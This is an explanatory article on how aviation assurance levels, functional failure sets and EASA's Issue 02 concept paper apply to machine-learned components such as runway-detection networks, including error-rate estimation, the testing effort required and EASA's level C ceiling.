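The authorities demonstrate their method with a hypothetical controller for an airliner's flaps, the surfaces that extend from the wing for take-off and landing. It has a command lane and a monitor lane. The command lane signals the flap motor to move, but the motor runs only if the monitor lane enables it. Each lane also sends its own signal to the brakes that hold the flaps in place. The authorities did not assign assurance levels to the lanes, so the levels here are illustrative.

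One of the failure conditions is uncommanded deployment of the flaps, which is catastrophic. If the two lanes share nothing that matters, the command lane must issue a false command and the monitor lane must wrongly enable it. The function stays at level A, and the two lanes form a functional failure set with two members. The manufacturer can then develop the items in three ways:

- command lane at A, monitor lane at C
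- command lane at C, monitor lane at A
- both lanes at B.

A manufacturer with a complicated command lane and a simple monitor would probably prefer to assign level A to the monitor, because level A work costs less on a small program. Monitors appeal to developers of learned components for the same reason.

Other failure conditions may rule that choice out. Losing the flaps without any warning to the crew is also catastrophic in this example. It requires two failures: the brakes do not release, and the controller does not detect that the flaps have not moved. The processor in the monitor lane handles both the brake release and the check on flap movement, so a single design error in it could cause both failures.

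Under the assignment rules, a processor that can cause a catastrophic condition by itself needs level A. The Certification Management Team also expects the manufacturer to revise the architecture or add other safeguards, because it finds the lack of protection unacceptable.

The team accepts a similar-looking pair of errors for the same failure condition, in which one software error in the command lane prevents the brakes from releasing and another in the monitor lane prevents that lane from reporting the fault. Here the two programs perform different functions under different requirements, and each has its own DO-178C process, documentation and processor. The manufacturer would still have to look for mistakes that could enter both programs through a shared tool, library or model.

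Identical parts can also be acceptable if something else limits the effects of their errors. Both lanes use the same type of interface chip, so a design flaw in it could corrupt the flap position that both send to the flight controls. But the data include a check code, which lets the flight control system detect corrupted values and switch to a safe default.

The block diagram of this controller shows two lanes in every case, so engineers have to trace specific errors through specific parts to find out whether the lanes count as two members or one.

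### What a level buys

Under DO-178C, developers must demonstrate more results, called objectives, for software at a higher level. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) lists 71 objectives for level A, 69 for B, 62 for C and 26 for D. Level E has none. Some objectives must also be met "with independence", meaning that someone other than the author does the checking.

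| Level | Objectives | With independent checking | Main checks that disappear compared with the level above |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 71 | 30 | |
| B | 69 | 18 | Tests showing that each condition in a decision matters by itself; verification of machine code that does not trace to the source code |
| C | 62 | 5 | Tests that take every decision both ways; reviews of whether the requirements and design suit the target computer; some reviews of whether they can be verified |
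| D | 26 | 2 | Most reviews of the detailed design and source code; tests against detailed requirements; measurement of which statements the tests exercise |

The testing checks are easiest to see in a single line of code. Suppose the flap controller should release the brakes only if the pilot has moved the lever *and* the monitor agrees, but a programmer types "or" instead.

At level C, the tests must exercise every statement, so one test in which both conditions are true and the brakes release could be enough for this line. At level B, the tests must also produce the opposite decision. A test in which both conditions are false does that, but the faulty program passes this test too, because it correctly keeps the brakes on.

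Level A requires modified condition/decision coverage, so tests must show that each condition can change the decision by itself. The testers therefore have to test the case where the lever has moved but the monitor does not agree. They find the error because the brakes release when they should not. A good tester working from the requirements might have tried that case at level B or C, but only level A requires it.

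Levels A and B differ by only two objectives, but the number that need an independent checker falls from 30 to 18. The largest difference is between levels C and D. At level D, developers still test the program against its high-level requirements, but nobody has to review the source code.

Because of that break, a monitor saves more work in a hazardous function than in a catastrophic one. For a catastrophic condition, two items at level A have 142 objectives in total, which option 1 reduces to 133 and option 2 to 138. For a hazardous condition, two items at level B have 138 objectives, and option 1 reduces this to 95 by moving one item to level D. These totals are a poor guide to hours of work, since one objective may take an afternoon and another several months. But they show why level D could be attractive for one part of a hazardous function such as the runway guidance a pilot follows,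 if the regulator's limits on learned components allowed it.

### The argument for a lower level

The argument for using two less rigorously developed members in place of one developed with full rigour depends on three premises: the failure condition occurs only if both members err, their errors are independent, and rigour makes errors less likely, so that even a member at the lower level is usually right.

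The premise that both the command lane and the monitor must err holds only for errors the monitor covers. Suppose a flap monitor reacts only when the flaps are more than five degrees from their commanded position, but an error of four degrees is already dangerous near the ground. For errors between four and five degrees, the command lane can cause the failure condition alone, so it is the only member of its failure set and needs the full assurance level. The Certification Management Team therefore asks applicants to specify which cases each monitor covers, including its thresholds, timing and the phases of flight in which it operates. Detecting a wrong command also doesn't help if the same error blocks the switch to a backup.

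The two options need different degrees of independence, and a little algebra can quantify the difference. Let *a* be the chance that a development error makes a level A item give a dangerous output on a given flight, and let *b* be the same chance for a level B item. Let *c* be the chance that, if a first level B item goes wrong, its level B partner goes wrong in the same dangerous way on the same flight.

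Under option 2, the chance that both go wrong is *b* × *c*. This is no worse than a single level A item if

*b* × *c* ≤ *a*, or equivalently *c* ≤ *a* / *b*.

If errors were ten times as common at level B as at level A, the partner could share at most one in ten of the first item's errors, or one in a hundred if they were a hundred times as common. Complete independence would make *c* equal to *b*, which is presumably tiny. But experiments in which separate teams wrote the same program have found more shared errors than independence predicts.

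Option 1 is less sensitive to shared errors. The condition occurs only if the level A member errs, so the probability of the condition cannot exceed *a*, even if the level C member errs on exactly the same flights. This holds only if the level A member can prevent the condition by itself and the level C member cannot disable it. A level A monitor that cannot detect a wide range of hazardous cases does not meet the first requirement, even if its code contains no errors.

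With option 1, the applicant mainly has to show that the strong member is sufficient. With option 2, neither member is strong enough alone, so the applicant relies on evidence that their errors differ.

### Whether rigour makes errors rarer

Nobody has measured *a* or *b*, and the rules don't specify error rates for the levels. EASA stated in a note in its 2016 proposal that there was no direct correlation between a component's level and the probability of a failure condition.

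Textron Aviation used that note to argue against the proposal. The regulation for large aeroplanes relates the severity of a failure condition to its probability. Textron argued that if assurance levels cannot be converted into probabilities, guidance based on them does not support compliance with that regulation. It wanted EASA to put the relationship between severity and assurance levels into the regulation itself.

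EASA declined, answering that applicants have to deal with development errors as well as random failures. For errors, an objective such as "extremely improbable" becomes a level of confidence in the development process, such as level A. EASA thus explained how it uses the levels, but gave no evidence that level A work achieves anything close to the rarity "extremely improbable" implies.

Other commenters thought it was a mistake to look for such a number. One, signing as "UoY", had seen several organisations complete their assurance work and then try to claim a probability for it, and called this "theoretically and practically incorrect". On this view, probability targets and assurance levels are separate requirements, and work on one does not count towards the other. Syiad Al-Duri likewise warned that newcomers might wrongly see an assurance level as a way to lower the failure rate.

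The numbers are also missing for a practical reason. Engineers would need about three billion hours of representative operation without an error to show by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that a program errs less than once in a billion hours. That would take about 340,000 years on one computer. Regulators cannot wait that long, so they examine how the developers worked.

This defence is a convincing reason to demand more care where an error would do more harm. We can see that reviewing source code finds mistakes, and that the test with the moved lever exposes the wrong "or", without knowing a failure rate. The defence is less convincing for option 2, which treats two level B members as equivalent to one level A member. That equivalence implies a comparison of amounts, and a regulator who refuses to put numbers on levels can support it only with engineering judgement.

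The missing measurements do not necessarily make option 2 unsafe, though. If level A work removed hardly any more errors than level B work, *a* and *b* would be nearly equal, and a pair at level B would be at least as good as a single level A item almost regardless of how many errors the pair shared. Option 2 is harder to justify if level A is much better than level B, because the pair's independence then has to make up a larger difference. Critics who doubt that the extra rigour of level A achieves much therefore have less reason to object to replacing it with a second channel.

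But if items at the lower level erred often, their errors would often coincide, even without a common cause. The minimum levels in the options table guard against this. For a catastrophic condition, every member still has to meet level C, which includes source code reviews and tests that exercise every statement.

The 2025 agreement between the authorities further limits the use of architecture to lower assurance levels. The Certification Management Team distinguishes error minimisation, which means making errors rarer through rigorous development, from error tolerance, which means designing the system to survive them. It does not let either replace the other. Its main concern is with manufacturers who rely on rigour alone, but it also expects designers of critical systems on large aeroplanes to protect against shared errors wherever practical. For those systems, a monitor or an independent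 channel may be part of the minimum design. The rules for assigning levels remain in place, so a manufacturer can still use the options, but it can't present the monitor as an optional addition made in return for less work elsewhere.

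## What an assurance level can mean for a trained model

The options for lowering an assurance level assume that a component built to level B or C is usually right. With conventional software, engineers deal with the dangerous errors they know about before approval, so the remaining doubt is about errors nobody has found. The assurance level describes how hard the engineers looked for them.

The developers of a runway-finding network know in advance that it will sometimes be wrong. Even if they collect suitable images, label them correctly and train the network without mistakes, it may still misplace the runway in 1 of every 1,000 test images from inside the ODD. More data might reduce that to 1 in 2,000, but hardly anyone expects it to reach zero. An investigator may therefore be unable to trace a misplaced runway to a development error, such as a missing requirement or an "or" typed in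 place of an "and".

### Two questions about one network

An engineer therefore needs to know both whether the developers worked carefully enough and how often the network is wrong. The levels in DO-178C cover only how carefully the developers worked.

A more rigorous development process does not always produce a more accurate network. One team could document every image and every training run and still end up with a network that errs once in a hundred approaches, because the task is hard. Another could download images from the internet, keep no records and happen to produce a better network. Installing that second network would still be irresponsible, because nobody could trust the test result that suggests it is better.

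Loose testing can make a model look more accurate than it is. Cima and colleagues warn that developers who evaluate several models on the same test data must control this carefully, or they may invalidate their guarantees about new data. Suppose a team trains 100 networks that each err on 1% of images, and tests them all on the same 1,000 images. If the networks' errors are unrelated, the best one will probably make only three or four errors by luck, instead of the expected ten. The team would then report, in good faith, an error rate of 0.3% or 0.4% when the true rate is 1%.

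It may seem odd to speak of an error rate at all. A network that has stopped learning gives the same output whenever it receives the same input, just like the faulty line of code that always fails in the same conditions. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, answers that chance enters through the inputs. Nobody knows which image the camera will deliver next, but some images are more likely than others. Pai defines the model's failure probability by adding up the probabilities of all the inputs on which it is wrong:

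P(failure) = sum over all inputs *x* of P(*x*) × *w*(*x*),

where *w*(*x*) is 1 if the model is wrong on *x* and 0 if it is right. If low sun accounts for 1% of images and the network errs on exactly those, its failure probability is 1%. For a classifier with two possible answers, Pai proves that this equals the generalisation error, which is the average error rate over everything the model will meet in use. Machine learning engineers were already trying to estimate that quantity.

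### How EASA gets from test results to probabilities

EASA wants applicants to address both how carefully a model was developed and how often it makes errors. Its concept paper covers development under learning assurance, and error frequency in a series of "anticipated means of compliance", which are methods EASA expects to accept.

Applicants first choose metrics (SA-01-2), which must help show how reliable the ML constituent is. This rules out some measures that developers find convenient. For example, the average distance in pixels between the predicted and true runway edges helps a developer compare networks, but a safety analyst would rather know how often the error is large enough to put the landing path outside its limits.

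The MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) includes two test cases in which the performance measure does not reflect how an error affects safety. It is the final report of a two-year, EU-funded project that Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried out for EASA. One test case was a network that reproduces the lookup table of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for drones. The evaluation counted any departure from the table as an error, even if the drone would still have avoided the collision. The other test case was a system that transcribes air traffic controllers' speech, with a target of fewer than 10% wrong words. Under that target, a word missing from "good morning" counts as much as a digit missing from an altitude.

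Applicants also list the ways the constituent can fail and how to detect each one (SA-01-6). If the safety assessment has to be quantitative, the metrics should give a conservative estimate of each failure mode's probability (SA-01-7).

EASA divides the sources of uncertainty into two kinds (SA-01-4). Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, for example when the training images contain no runways under a low sun or the ODD leaves out smoke. Aleatory uncertainty comes from randomness in the data, such as sensor noise or small disagreements between the people who label runway edges. Adding the right data reduces epistemic uncertainty, but some aleatory uncertainty always remains. EASA therefore handles epistemic uncertainty through learning assurance, and asks applicants to minimise aleatory uncertainty, assess its effects on the system and allow for it in any calculation (SA-01-5).

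This resembles the division between development errors and random failures. But the cause of a wrong output can't be determined from the output alone. If the network misses a runway in haze, the developers may have collected too few hazy images, or the image may have had too little contrast for any network to find the runway. The measured error rate includes both cases.

Finally, applicants have to allow for the network doing worse in service than in development (SA-01-8). EASA gives an example of the whole procedure in nine steps, which for a runway network would go roughly like this:

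1. Describe what goes into the network, what should come out, and what conventional software does before and after.
2. List the failure modes, such as a missed runway or a misplaced corner.
3. Choose metrics and set provisional thresholds that would satisfy the safety objectives.
4. Work out how each metric converts into the probability of a failure mode.
5. Estimate how much worse the network might do on new data, and add a margin for it.
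6. Repeat the conversion with the margin included.
7. Show how later processing changes the probabilities, for instance by discarding a single bad frame.
8. Find the parts of the ODD where errors are unusually high, and deal with them through the architecture, operating limits or other measures.
9. Write the safety requirements.

If the margin in step 5 is too large, the applicant can either constrain the training to get a tighter estimate or go back and change the system. EASA acknowledges in a footnote that relating probability in machine learning to safety analysis is challenging and needs further investigation.

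### A worked example with twelve images

Pai starts with the safety objective and works down to the error rate a network may have. The example is a system that warns the crew of a taxiing aircraft when they approach a No Entry sign. Pilots still look out for signs, so the failure conditions are only Minor, with a limit of 1 in 1,000 per flight hour. After the safety assessment divides up this limit, the sign detector may miss a sign in at most 2 of every 10,000 taxi operations.

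The network does not need to be as reliable on a single image as the detector must be overall, because the detector gets twelve images of each sign. That number follows from the aircraft's taxi speed and braking ability, the pilot's reaction time and the distance at which the camera must see the sign. Conventional processing confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least six of the twelve images, so the detector fails only if the network misses the sign in seven or more.

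If misses are independent, a miss rate of 12.4% per image would just satisfy the limit. Pai sets the requirement at 10%, which gives

P(7 or more misses in 12) ≈ 0.00005,

or a quarter of what the safety assessment allows. A network that misses one image in ten thus becomes a detector that misses one sign in 20,000. This is a useful result for a designer, who would otherwise have no way of knowing whether 90% accuracy is hopeless or ample.

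It depends heavily on independence, an assumption that Pai defends for this example. If the results were completely dependent, so that the network always found the sign in all twelve images or in none, the detector would miss one sign in ten, 500 times the limit.

A less extreme case is more worrying because it could pass the tests. Suppose the network misses 90% of images in the 2% of taxi operations affected by glare, and 8% in all others. Its average miss rate is 9.6%, so it meets the requirement. But in glare the network almost always misses seven or more of the twelve images, so the detector fails in about 2% of operations, 100 times the limit.

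### What an average leaves out

EASA notes that the errors it asks applicants to estimate are "quantities on average". In the following invented error profile for a runway network, "wrong" means the network gives dangerously misleading guidance at some point in the approach.

| Condition | Share of approaches | Wrong in this condition | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 90% | 1 in 10,000 | 0.009% |
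| Haze | 9% | 1 in 1,000 | 0.009% |
| Low sun ahead | 1% | 1 in 20 | 0.050% |
| All approaches | 100% | About 1 in 1,500 | 0.068% |

The error rate under a low sun is more than 70 times the average. The error rate in any condition cannot exceed the average divided by that condition's share of approaches, but for low sun this limit is 6.8%, which is too high to be reassuring. For any condition rarer than about 1 in 1,500 approaches, the average sets no limit, because the network could be wrong every time without raising the average above 0.068%.

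The regulators' limits are also averages per flight hour, so a manufacturer might reasonably ask why a trained model should face a stricter test. One reason is that a worn-out electronic part adds about the same risk to every approach, whereas a model's errors recur under the conditions that cause them. If low sun affected 20% of approaches at an airport with a west-facing runway and many evening flights, the same network would be wrong there about once in 100 approaches. Pilots based at that airport would face that error rate however well the network performed elsewhere.

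Step 8 of EASA's example is meant to catch this, but it works only for conditions that somebody thought to record. Engineers can sort test images by the height of the sun if they know the time, date and heading of each flight, but not by a parameter missing from the ODD.

### The generalisation gap

A network can fit its training images so closely that it performs much better on them than on new images. EASA calls the error on the training data the in-sample error and the expected error in operation the out-of-sample error. The difference between them is the generalisation gap. If a network is wrong on 0.1% of its training images and 0.4% of the images it processes in service, the gap is 0.3 percentage points.

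Nobody can measure the out-of-sample error directly before the network enters service. Statistical learning theory offers a bound instead: with high probability over the possible training sets, the gap is smaller than some value. EASA gives a standard example, in which *n* is the number of training examples, δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails, and *d* is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, a measure of how complicated a pattern the type of model can fit:

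gap < √[(*d* × ln(2*n*/*d*) + ln(1/δ)) / *n*]

More data tightens the bound and a more flexible model loosens it. For a VC dimension of one million, which would be modest for an image network, ten million training images give a bound of about 55 percentage points. Within that bound, a network with almost no errors in training could still be wrong on half of new images. Getting the bound below one percentage point would take over 120 billion images.

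EASA acknowledged this problem and looked to the MLEAP project for something better. The MLEAP Consortium tried several bounds on a small task, recognising clothing in pictures, and then on the aviation cases. Relatively small networks could have tight bounds, which gave some confidence that they would perform in service as they had in testing. For deep networks the bounds were "vacuous", meaning too loose to exclude even very bad performance. The bounds also assume that the data represent real operation, which the consortium considered untrue in practice. It concluded that bounds alone cannot guarantee generalisation.

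The MLEAP Consortium asked what 95% accuracy means if nobody knows how the other 5% of cases are distributed. It proposed "generalisation assurance", a collection of evidence that includes statistical tests, simulation, intervals around individual predictions and close study of the remaining errors. This is sensible advice, but it replaces one number that an analyst could have used with many pieces of evidence that an expert has to judge.

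Developers can avoid the model's complexity altogether by using a separate test set. For that approach Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality, which gives the number of independent samples needed to keep the estimate within ε of the true error rate:

*n* ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

With a tolerance of 1.2 percentage points and a 1 in 1,000 chance of exceeding it, the No Entry network needs 26,393 samples. This is a realistic number of pictures, and it does not grow with the size of the network. The formula suits error rates of several per cent, but a tolerance of 1 in 100,000 at 95% confidence would require over 18 billion samples.

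Some models allow a much stronger result than a statistical bound. ACAS X, the family that includes ACAS Xu, looks up its advice in precalculated tables. These tables are hard to fit on certified aircraft computers, so researchers compress them into neural networks. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes running such a network on every table entry and storing each case where its answer differs from the table's. This makes the generalisation gap zero over the whole table.

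The method needs a finite list of inputs and a correct answer for each, and camera images provide neither in practice. Even in greyscale, the number of possible images of 512 by 512 pixels has more than 630,000 digits, and the network is needed precisely because nobody can write down the right answer for each. Even for collision avoidance, the sweep only shows that the network agrees with the lookup table. The MLEAP Consortium points out that a drone's sensors may misjudge another aircraft's speed or position, in which case the system would look up the correct answer for a situation other than the one it is in.

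### How much testing a low error rate takes

For rare errors, it is more efficient to run many trials and see whether any fail. If the true probability of failure is *p*, the chance of getting through *n* independent trials without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly

*p* ≈ 3/*n*,

because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. After *n* trials with no failure, an engineer can therefore be 95% confident that the failure probability is below about 3/*n*. Even if Daedalean's eighteen approaches in Florida had all been faultless, they would only have shown that fewer than about 15% of such approaches go wrong.

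| Limit per hour | Class of failure condition | Failure-free hours needed | On one aircraft flying nonstop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | Minor | 3,000 | 4 months |
| 10⁻⁵ | Major | 300,000 | 34 years |
| 10⁻⁷ | Hazardous | 30 million | 3,400 years |

These figures apply if the network can cause the failure condition by itself. A thousand light aircraft, each flying 300 hours a year, would accumulate the 300,000 hours needed for a Major condition in one year and the hours needed for a Hazardous condition in a century. A single failure during the 300,000 hours would raise the requirement for a Major condition to about 474,000 hours.

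Manufacturers will want to shorten flight testing by replaying recorded flights through the network, which is much cheaper than flying again each time they retrain it. But once they have used the recordings to find and fix errors, they can no longer use them as an independent test. EASA warns that developers who go back to improve the data or the training in this way may have to create a new test set. Simulated flights are cheaper still, but EASA says test data should ideally come from the real world, with synthetic data as a supplement.

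Counting video frames is a more tempting shortcut because it makes a few weeks of flying appear able to replace decades. At ten frames a second, the last two minutes of an approach produce 1,200 images, so 250 approaches produce 300,000.

But consecutive frames are nearly the same picture. They show the same runway in the same weather, through the same smear on the lens, a tenth of a second apart. If the network handles one frame correctly, it will very probably handle the next one correctly too, and engineers learn little from checking. Statisticians have a formula for samples that come in groups like this. If each group holds *m* samples and the correlation between errors within a group is ρ, then *n* samples are worth about

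*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, the 300,000 frames are worth about 500, or two per approach. With a correlation of 1, they are worth 250. And a test with no errors gives engineers no data from which to estimate the correlation, so they would have to assume a value or take one from other tests.

The same problem affects Pai's 26,393 samples. A developer could collect that many images from about 2,200 encounters with a sign, at twelve images each, but the images would not all be independent samples. The MLEAP Consortium lists data that are not independent among the common weaknesses in machine learning practice.

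The error rate also needs to be stated per flight hour, not per frame. Even 300,000 independent frames without an error would only support an upper limit of 1 in 100,000 on the error rate per frame, and an hour of video at this frame rate contains 36,000 frames. To support a limit per flight hour, developers would have to show how errors in single frames combine into dangerous guidance, so they would again need to know whether bad frames tend to occur together.

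Whole approaches make better trials, though they are not fully independent either. Fifty approaches to one runway on one clear afternoon share the same light, markings and surroundings, so testing at a new airport or in a new season adds more than another approach to the same runway. Testers also need to seek out difficult conditions. In the invented error profile above, 3,000 ordinary approaches would include about 30 under a low sun, but showing an error rate below 1% in that condition takes 300 without a failure.

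### The case against a failure probability

SAE International and EUROCAE described a trained model differently when they presented their joint committee's draft standard to the FAA in August 2025. They said that a deployed model "is software" and is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. A qualified model may still have open problem reports, which record known defects. In this scheme, only the hardware that runs the model can fail randomly.

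This still allows trained models to make errors, because the same presentation equates safety in machine learning with meeting performance thresholds and accepting some error. An altimeter that reads 20 feet too high has not failed if its specification allows 30. Likewise, if the requirements let a network miss 10% of images, a single missed image is not a defect. The question is whether the developers can show that the network meets its threshold.

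There are good reasons not to express a network's assurance level as a failure probability. That probability depends on where people fly as well as on the network. The hypothetical runway network was wrong once in 1,500 approaches overall but once in 100 at the west-facing airport, with identical weights. Listing either figure beside a power supply's failure rate would make the figure look more certain than it is. Manufacturers might also use a good test score to justify less careful development.

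Pai's definition could also apply to ordinary programs, since they too fail on some inputs and not others. A sceptic can fairly ask why trained models should be assigned a failure probability when regulators have refused to assign one to software for decades.

Regulators refuse to assign failure probabilities to software because careful development should make errors rare and nobody can measure them. Neither reason holds for a network whose developers have measured an error rate of 1 in 1,000. Leaving that rate out of the safety analysis would treat the probability of error as zero when errors are known to occur. Uncertainty about the rate is a weaker reason to omit it than it seems because, as EASA points out, hardware failure rates are often imprecise too, and analysts already have to choose values that do not compromise safety.

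The threshold, a requirement to miss no more than 10% of images, is still a statement about probability. Somebody working on the whole system has to show that the aircraft is safe when the network misses that many. The committee's verdict can show whether the developers met the requirement, but not whether the requirement was strict enough.

EASA and the committee disagree mainly about whether an estimated error rate is sound enough to combine with hardware failure rates. The answer depends on how low the rate has to be. Pai's sign detector would need some tens of thousands of independent samples, which a determined company could collect. For a network that could cause a Hazardous condition alone, no feasible amount of testing would support the estimate, and the calculation would mostly reflect the analyst's assumptions. EASA's approach is therefore convincing where a network can be allowed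 fairly frequent errors. Where errors must be extremely rare, the committee's caution about numbers is justified, but a pass or fail verdict provides no better evidence that they are rare.

Suppose wrong guidance from a neural network is classified as Hazardous, each flight lasts an hour and includes one approach, and the network is dangerously wrong in 1 approach in 1,000. To meet the limit of 1 in 10 million per flight hour, the rest of the system would have to catch all but 1 in 10,000 of those errors. Developing the network to level B instead of level C would not loosen that requirement unless the extra work also made the network more accurate.

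## What EASA allows for learned components

EASA does not yet accept level B for learned components. In Issue 02 of its concept paper, EASA makes level C the highest level for any item inside an ML constituent, the bounded unit that holds the model and the processing around it. It also tells applicants not to lower the level of items inside that unit. EASA intends to revisit these limits once the industry has more experience with machine learning.

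### The rules in Issue 02

Applicants first analyse the whole system and its functions, then allocate assurance levels down to the constituent. For aircraft systems, EASA refers them to ARP4754B and ARP4761, adapted where necessary. Because this is the ordinary procedure, applicants can still use its options for assigning different levels to the members of a functional failure set. EASA adds its own upper limit within the constituent.

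| How the model learns | Highest level on aircraft | Highest level in air traffic management |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised: from examples labelled with the right answer | IDAL C | SWAL 3 or AL 4 |
| Unsupervised: from unlabelled data | IDAL D | SWAL 4 or AL 5 |

A network that learns from images in which people have marked the runway is supervised, so its ceiling is C.

The highest assurance level EASA allows for supervised learning is slightly lower in air traffic management than in aircraft. EASA's table of equivalent levels puts level C for aircraft in the same column as SWAL 2 and AL 3, but EASA allows supervised learning only at level C, not at the other two.

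EASA gives two reasons for the ceiling on supervised learning. It has little operational experience with its own guidance, and it has no method of compliance to suggest for some of the hardest objectives at the highest levels. It considers the methods for unsupervised learning even less mature, citing bounds on the generalisation gap as an example.

These are reasons to wait for evidence, and EASA does not argue that a trained model could never deserve level A. However, operational experience and new assurance methods may arrive at very different times. A few years of service at level C would provide the experience, but not a useful generalisation bound for a deep network, which the MLEAP project failed to find. If EASA waits for both, the ceiling could last a long time.

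Issue 01, which EASA published in December 2021, covered only AI Level 1. Issue 02 extended the guidance to AI Level 2, where the system can act by itself, and added a first set of objectives for unsupervised learning. It did not raise the highest assurance level allowed for a supervised model, which is level C whether the model acts or only displays information.

The concept paper is not law, but EASA can apply it to a particular project through a Certification Review Item, a document that sets out what EASA expects on a specific certification issue. A manufacturer is therefore likely to face the ceiling as a condition of its own project. EASA also warns that following the paper does not guarantee approval.

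### What the ban on reduction covers

EASA says that "no assurance level reduction should be performed for items within AI/ML constituents". Suppose a runway network is alone in its constituent, and an independent conventional channel is outside it. It is not clear from EASA's wording whether that channel can lower the network's assurance level.

On a narrow reading, the applicant can use the architecture to set a lower level for the constituent as a whole, and every item inside must then meet that level. On a broad reading, the network is an item within a constituent, so the applicant cannot give it a lower level than the failure condition requires, for any reason. Combined with the ceiling, the broad reading would keep learned components out of any functional failure set for a Hazardous or Catastrophic condition, no matter what else the set contained.

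The narrow reading fits the rest of Issue 02 better. EASA tells applicants to allocate assurance levels down to the constituent, using standards that take architecture into account. Immediately after the ban, it adds that different constituents in one subsystem may have different levels. It also expects some applicants to duplicate a function in independent items, and asks them to check that the expected improvement is real.

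This evidence is only suggestive. Two constituents might have different levels simply because they contribute to different failure conditions. EASA also discusses duplication as a way to improve reliability, which an applicant might want even if it doesn't lower the assurance level.

EASA's landing use case does not settle which reading is correct. Its worst failure condition is Hazardous, so it starts at level B. On the narrow reading, Daedalean would need a monitor or another channel outside the constituent to bring the network down to C. On the broad reading, Daedalean would currently have no route to approval at that severity. EASA applied its guidance only partially to the use cases, so their inclusion does not show that it would approve them.

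An applicant should ask EASA which reading it intends before designing an aircraft around the answer.

### Four ways to build the landing guidance

On the narrow reading, engineers can combine the ceiling with the options table to see which architectures remain. The table below does this for undetected misleading guidance in the three illustrative uses of runway guidance, assuming supervised learning and independent channels.

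| Architecture | Advice in good visibility (Major) | Guidance the pilot follows (Hazardous) | Automatic landing (Catastrophic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model alone | Yes, at C | No, it needs B | No, it needs A |
| One model beside a conventional channel at A | Yes, at E or above | Yes, at D or C | Yes, at C only |
| Two models at C in separate constituents | Yes | Yes | No, the pair needs an A or two Bs |
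| Two models in one constituent | Yes, both at C | No, both need B | No, both need A |

EASA allows a model without independent protection to do nothing more critical than give advice in good visibility. Even this use is close to the limit, because the same product would need level B if EASA classed a false path as Hazardous.

A conventional channel at level A makes all three uses possible. For automatic landing, the conventional channel has level A and the model must have level C, which is the lowest level the options allow and the highest EASA accepts. EASA limits the levels of items, not functions, so the landing function can stay at level A with a level C network inside it.

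This arrangement depends on a conventional channel that can prevent the accident by itself. A manufacturer that already has such a channel may question whether it needs the network.

Two models at level C can replace a single level B item for guidance that the pilot follows. This is the only case in the table where learned components can do more than advise without a conventional component alongside them. The substitution is valid only if the models make errors at different times, which is hard to show for two networks that learned the same task. The same pair cannot support automatic landing, which requires at least one item at level A or two at level B, so adding more level C models would not help.

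#### Other failure conditions

The lowest levels in the table are hard to use in practice because they cover only misleading guidance. Suppose the system compares a model with a conventional channel and withdraws the guidance whenever they disagree. A model error alone can then no longer mislead the pilot, but it can cause a total loss of guidance. In the illustrative hazard table, that loss is Minor for advice and Major for the other two uses. The model therefore needs at least level D for advice and at least level C for the others.

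So if the pilot follows the model's guidance, the model cannot be built to level D. Level C is the only level that satisfies both the failure conditions and EASA.

EASA limits unsupervised models to level D, so an unsupervised model alone could serve only functions whose worst failure is Minor. For a Major condition, it would need to be paired with a conventional component at level C or a second, independent model at level D. For a Hazardous condition, it would need a conventional component at level B. It could not belong to the functional failure set for a Catastrophic condition, even alongside a level A channel, because every member of such a set needs at least level C.

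#### Where the applicant draws the boundary

The last two rows of the table could describe the same two networks running on the same computers. For guidance that the pilot follows, they qualify if the applicant places them in separate constituents, but not if it places both in one.

That gives applicants an incentive to divide a subsystem into more constituents. EASA defines a constituent as supporting one function of the subsystem. Two networks that both locate the runway arguably support one function, which would put them in one constituent. An applicant could reply that each network supports a separate channel with its own function, and the definition allows either reading. But renaming a function does not make two networks independent, so evidence of how the teams developed them should matter more than how a diagram divides them.

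The constituent's boundary also affects conventional software, because EASA's ceiling covers every item inside it, including the conventional processing before and after the model. Read literally, the ceiling excludes a constituent that contains a level A program for checking the model's output, even though that program would make the system safer. EASA may not intend this, because its explanation of how objectives scale refers to the criticality of "the item containing the ML model". Until EASA clarifies the point, an applicant who needs a conventional monitor at level A or B should place it outside the constituent.

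### How the objectives scale with the level

Once a constituent has a level, the applicant looks up what it owes. Chapter D of Issue 02 contains a table of about 130 objectives, covering everything from describing the intended users to recording data in service. Against each objective, EASA indicates one of three degrees of obligation at each assurance level:

- the applicant should satisfy it, with independent checking
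- the applicant should satisfy it
- the applicant may decide whether to satisfy it.

This resembles the scaling in DO-178C, but EASA adds a second scale, the AI level, and an objective may apply only at or above a certain level. For example, the objectives on human-machine teamwork have little relevance to a display that only shows a glide path. The display still has to meet the technical objectives for its assurance level, because EASA treats the AI level as largely independent of how critical an application is.

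EASA requires the full trustworthiness analysis, including the safety assessment, at every assurance level. The applicant needs the safety assessment to determine the assurance level and then which objectives it may skip. Some domains also have a separate scale for information security. At the lowest level of that scale, the applicant negotiates some objectives with the authority.

EASA gives no separate reason for the ban on reduction, but the scaling also suggests one. A level C constituent might contain a network and a simple conventional program that checks whether the network's output is plausible. If the options applied inside the constituent, the developer of a Major function could build the checking program to level C and assign the network to level E. EASA's table stops at level D, so the developer would have no learning assurance objectives to meet for the network, which is the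 part that most needs them and that regulators know least about.

ARP4754B allows the same trade between two conventional programs, but regulators have decades of experience with conventional software at every level and can judge what each level leaves out. EASA is still collecting that experience for learned components. The ban is therefore reasonable as a temporary measure, although it gives no credit to a well-designed checking program on the wrong side of the boundary.

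### Why an added safety net cannot replace the assessment

EASA expects that some applicants will be unable to open the "black box" far enough to satisfy every objective for learning assurance and explainability. Section C.5 of Issue 02, on "AI safety risk mitigation", allows them to add protection to address the remaining risk. EASA's main example is a monitor that checks the constituent's output in real time, disables the AI-based system when necessary and switches to a conventional backup. EASA also mentions letting the user switch the function off and, as a more distant idea, licensing an AI agent somewhat as a pilot is licensed.

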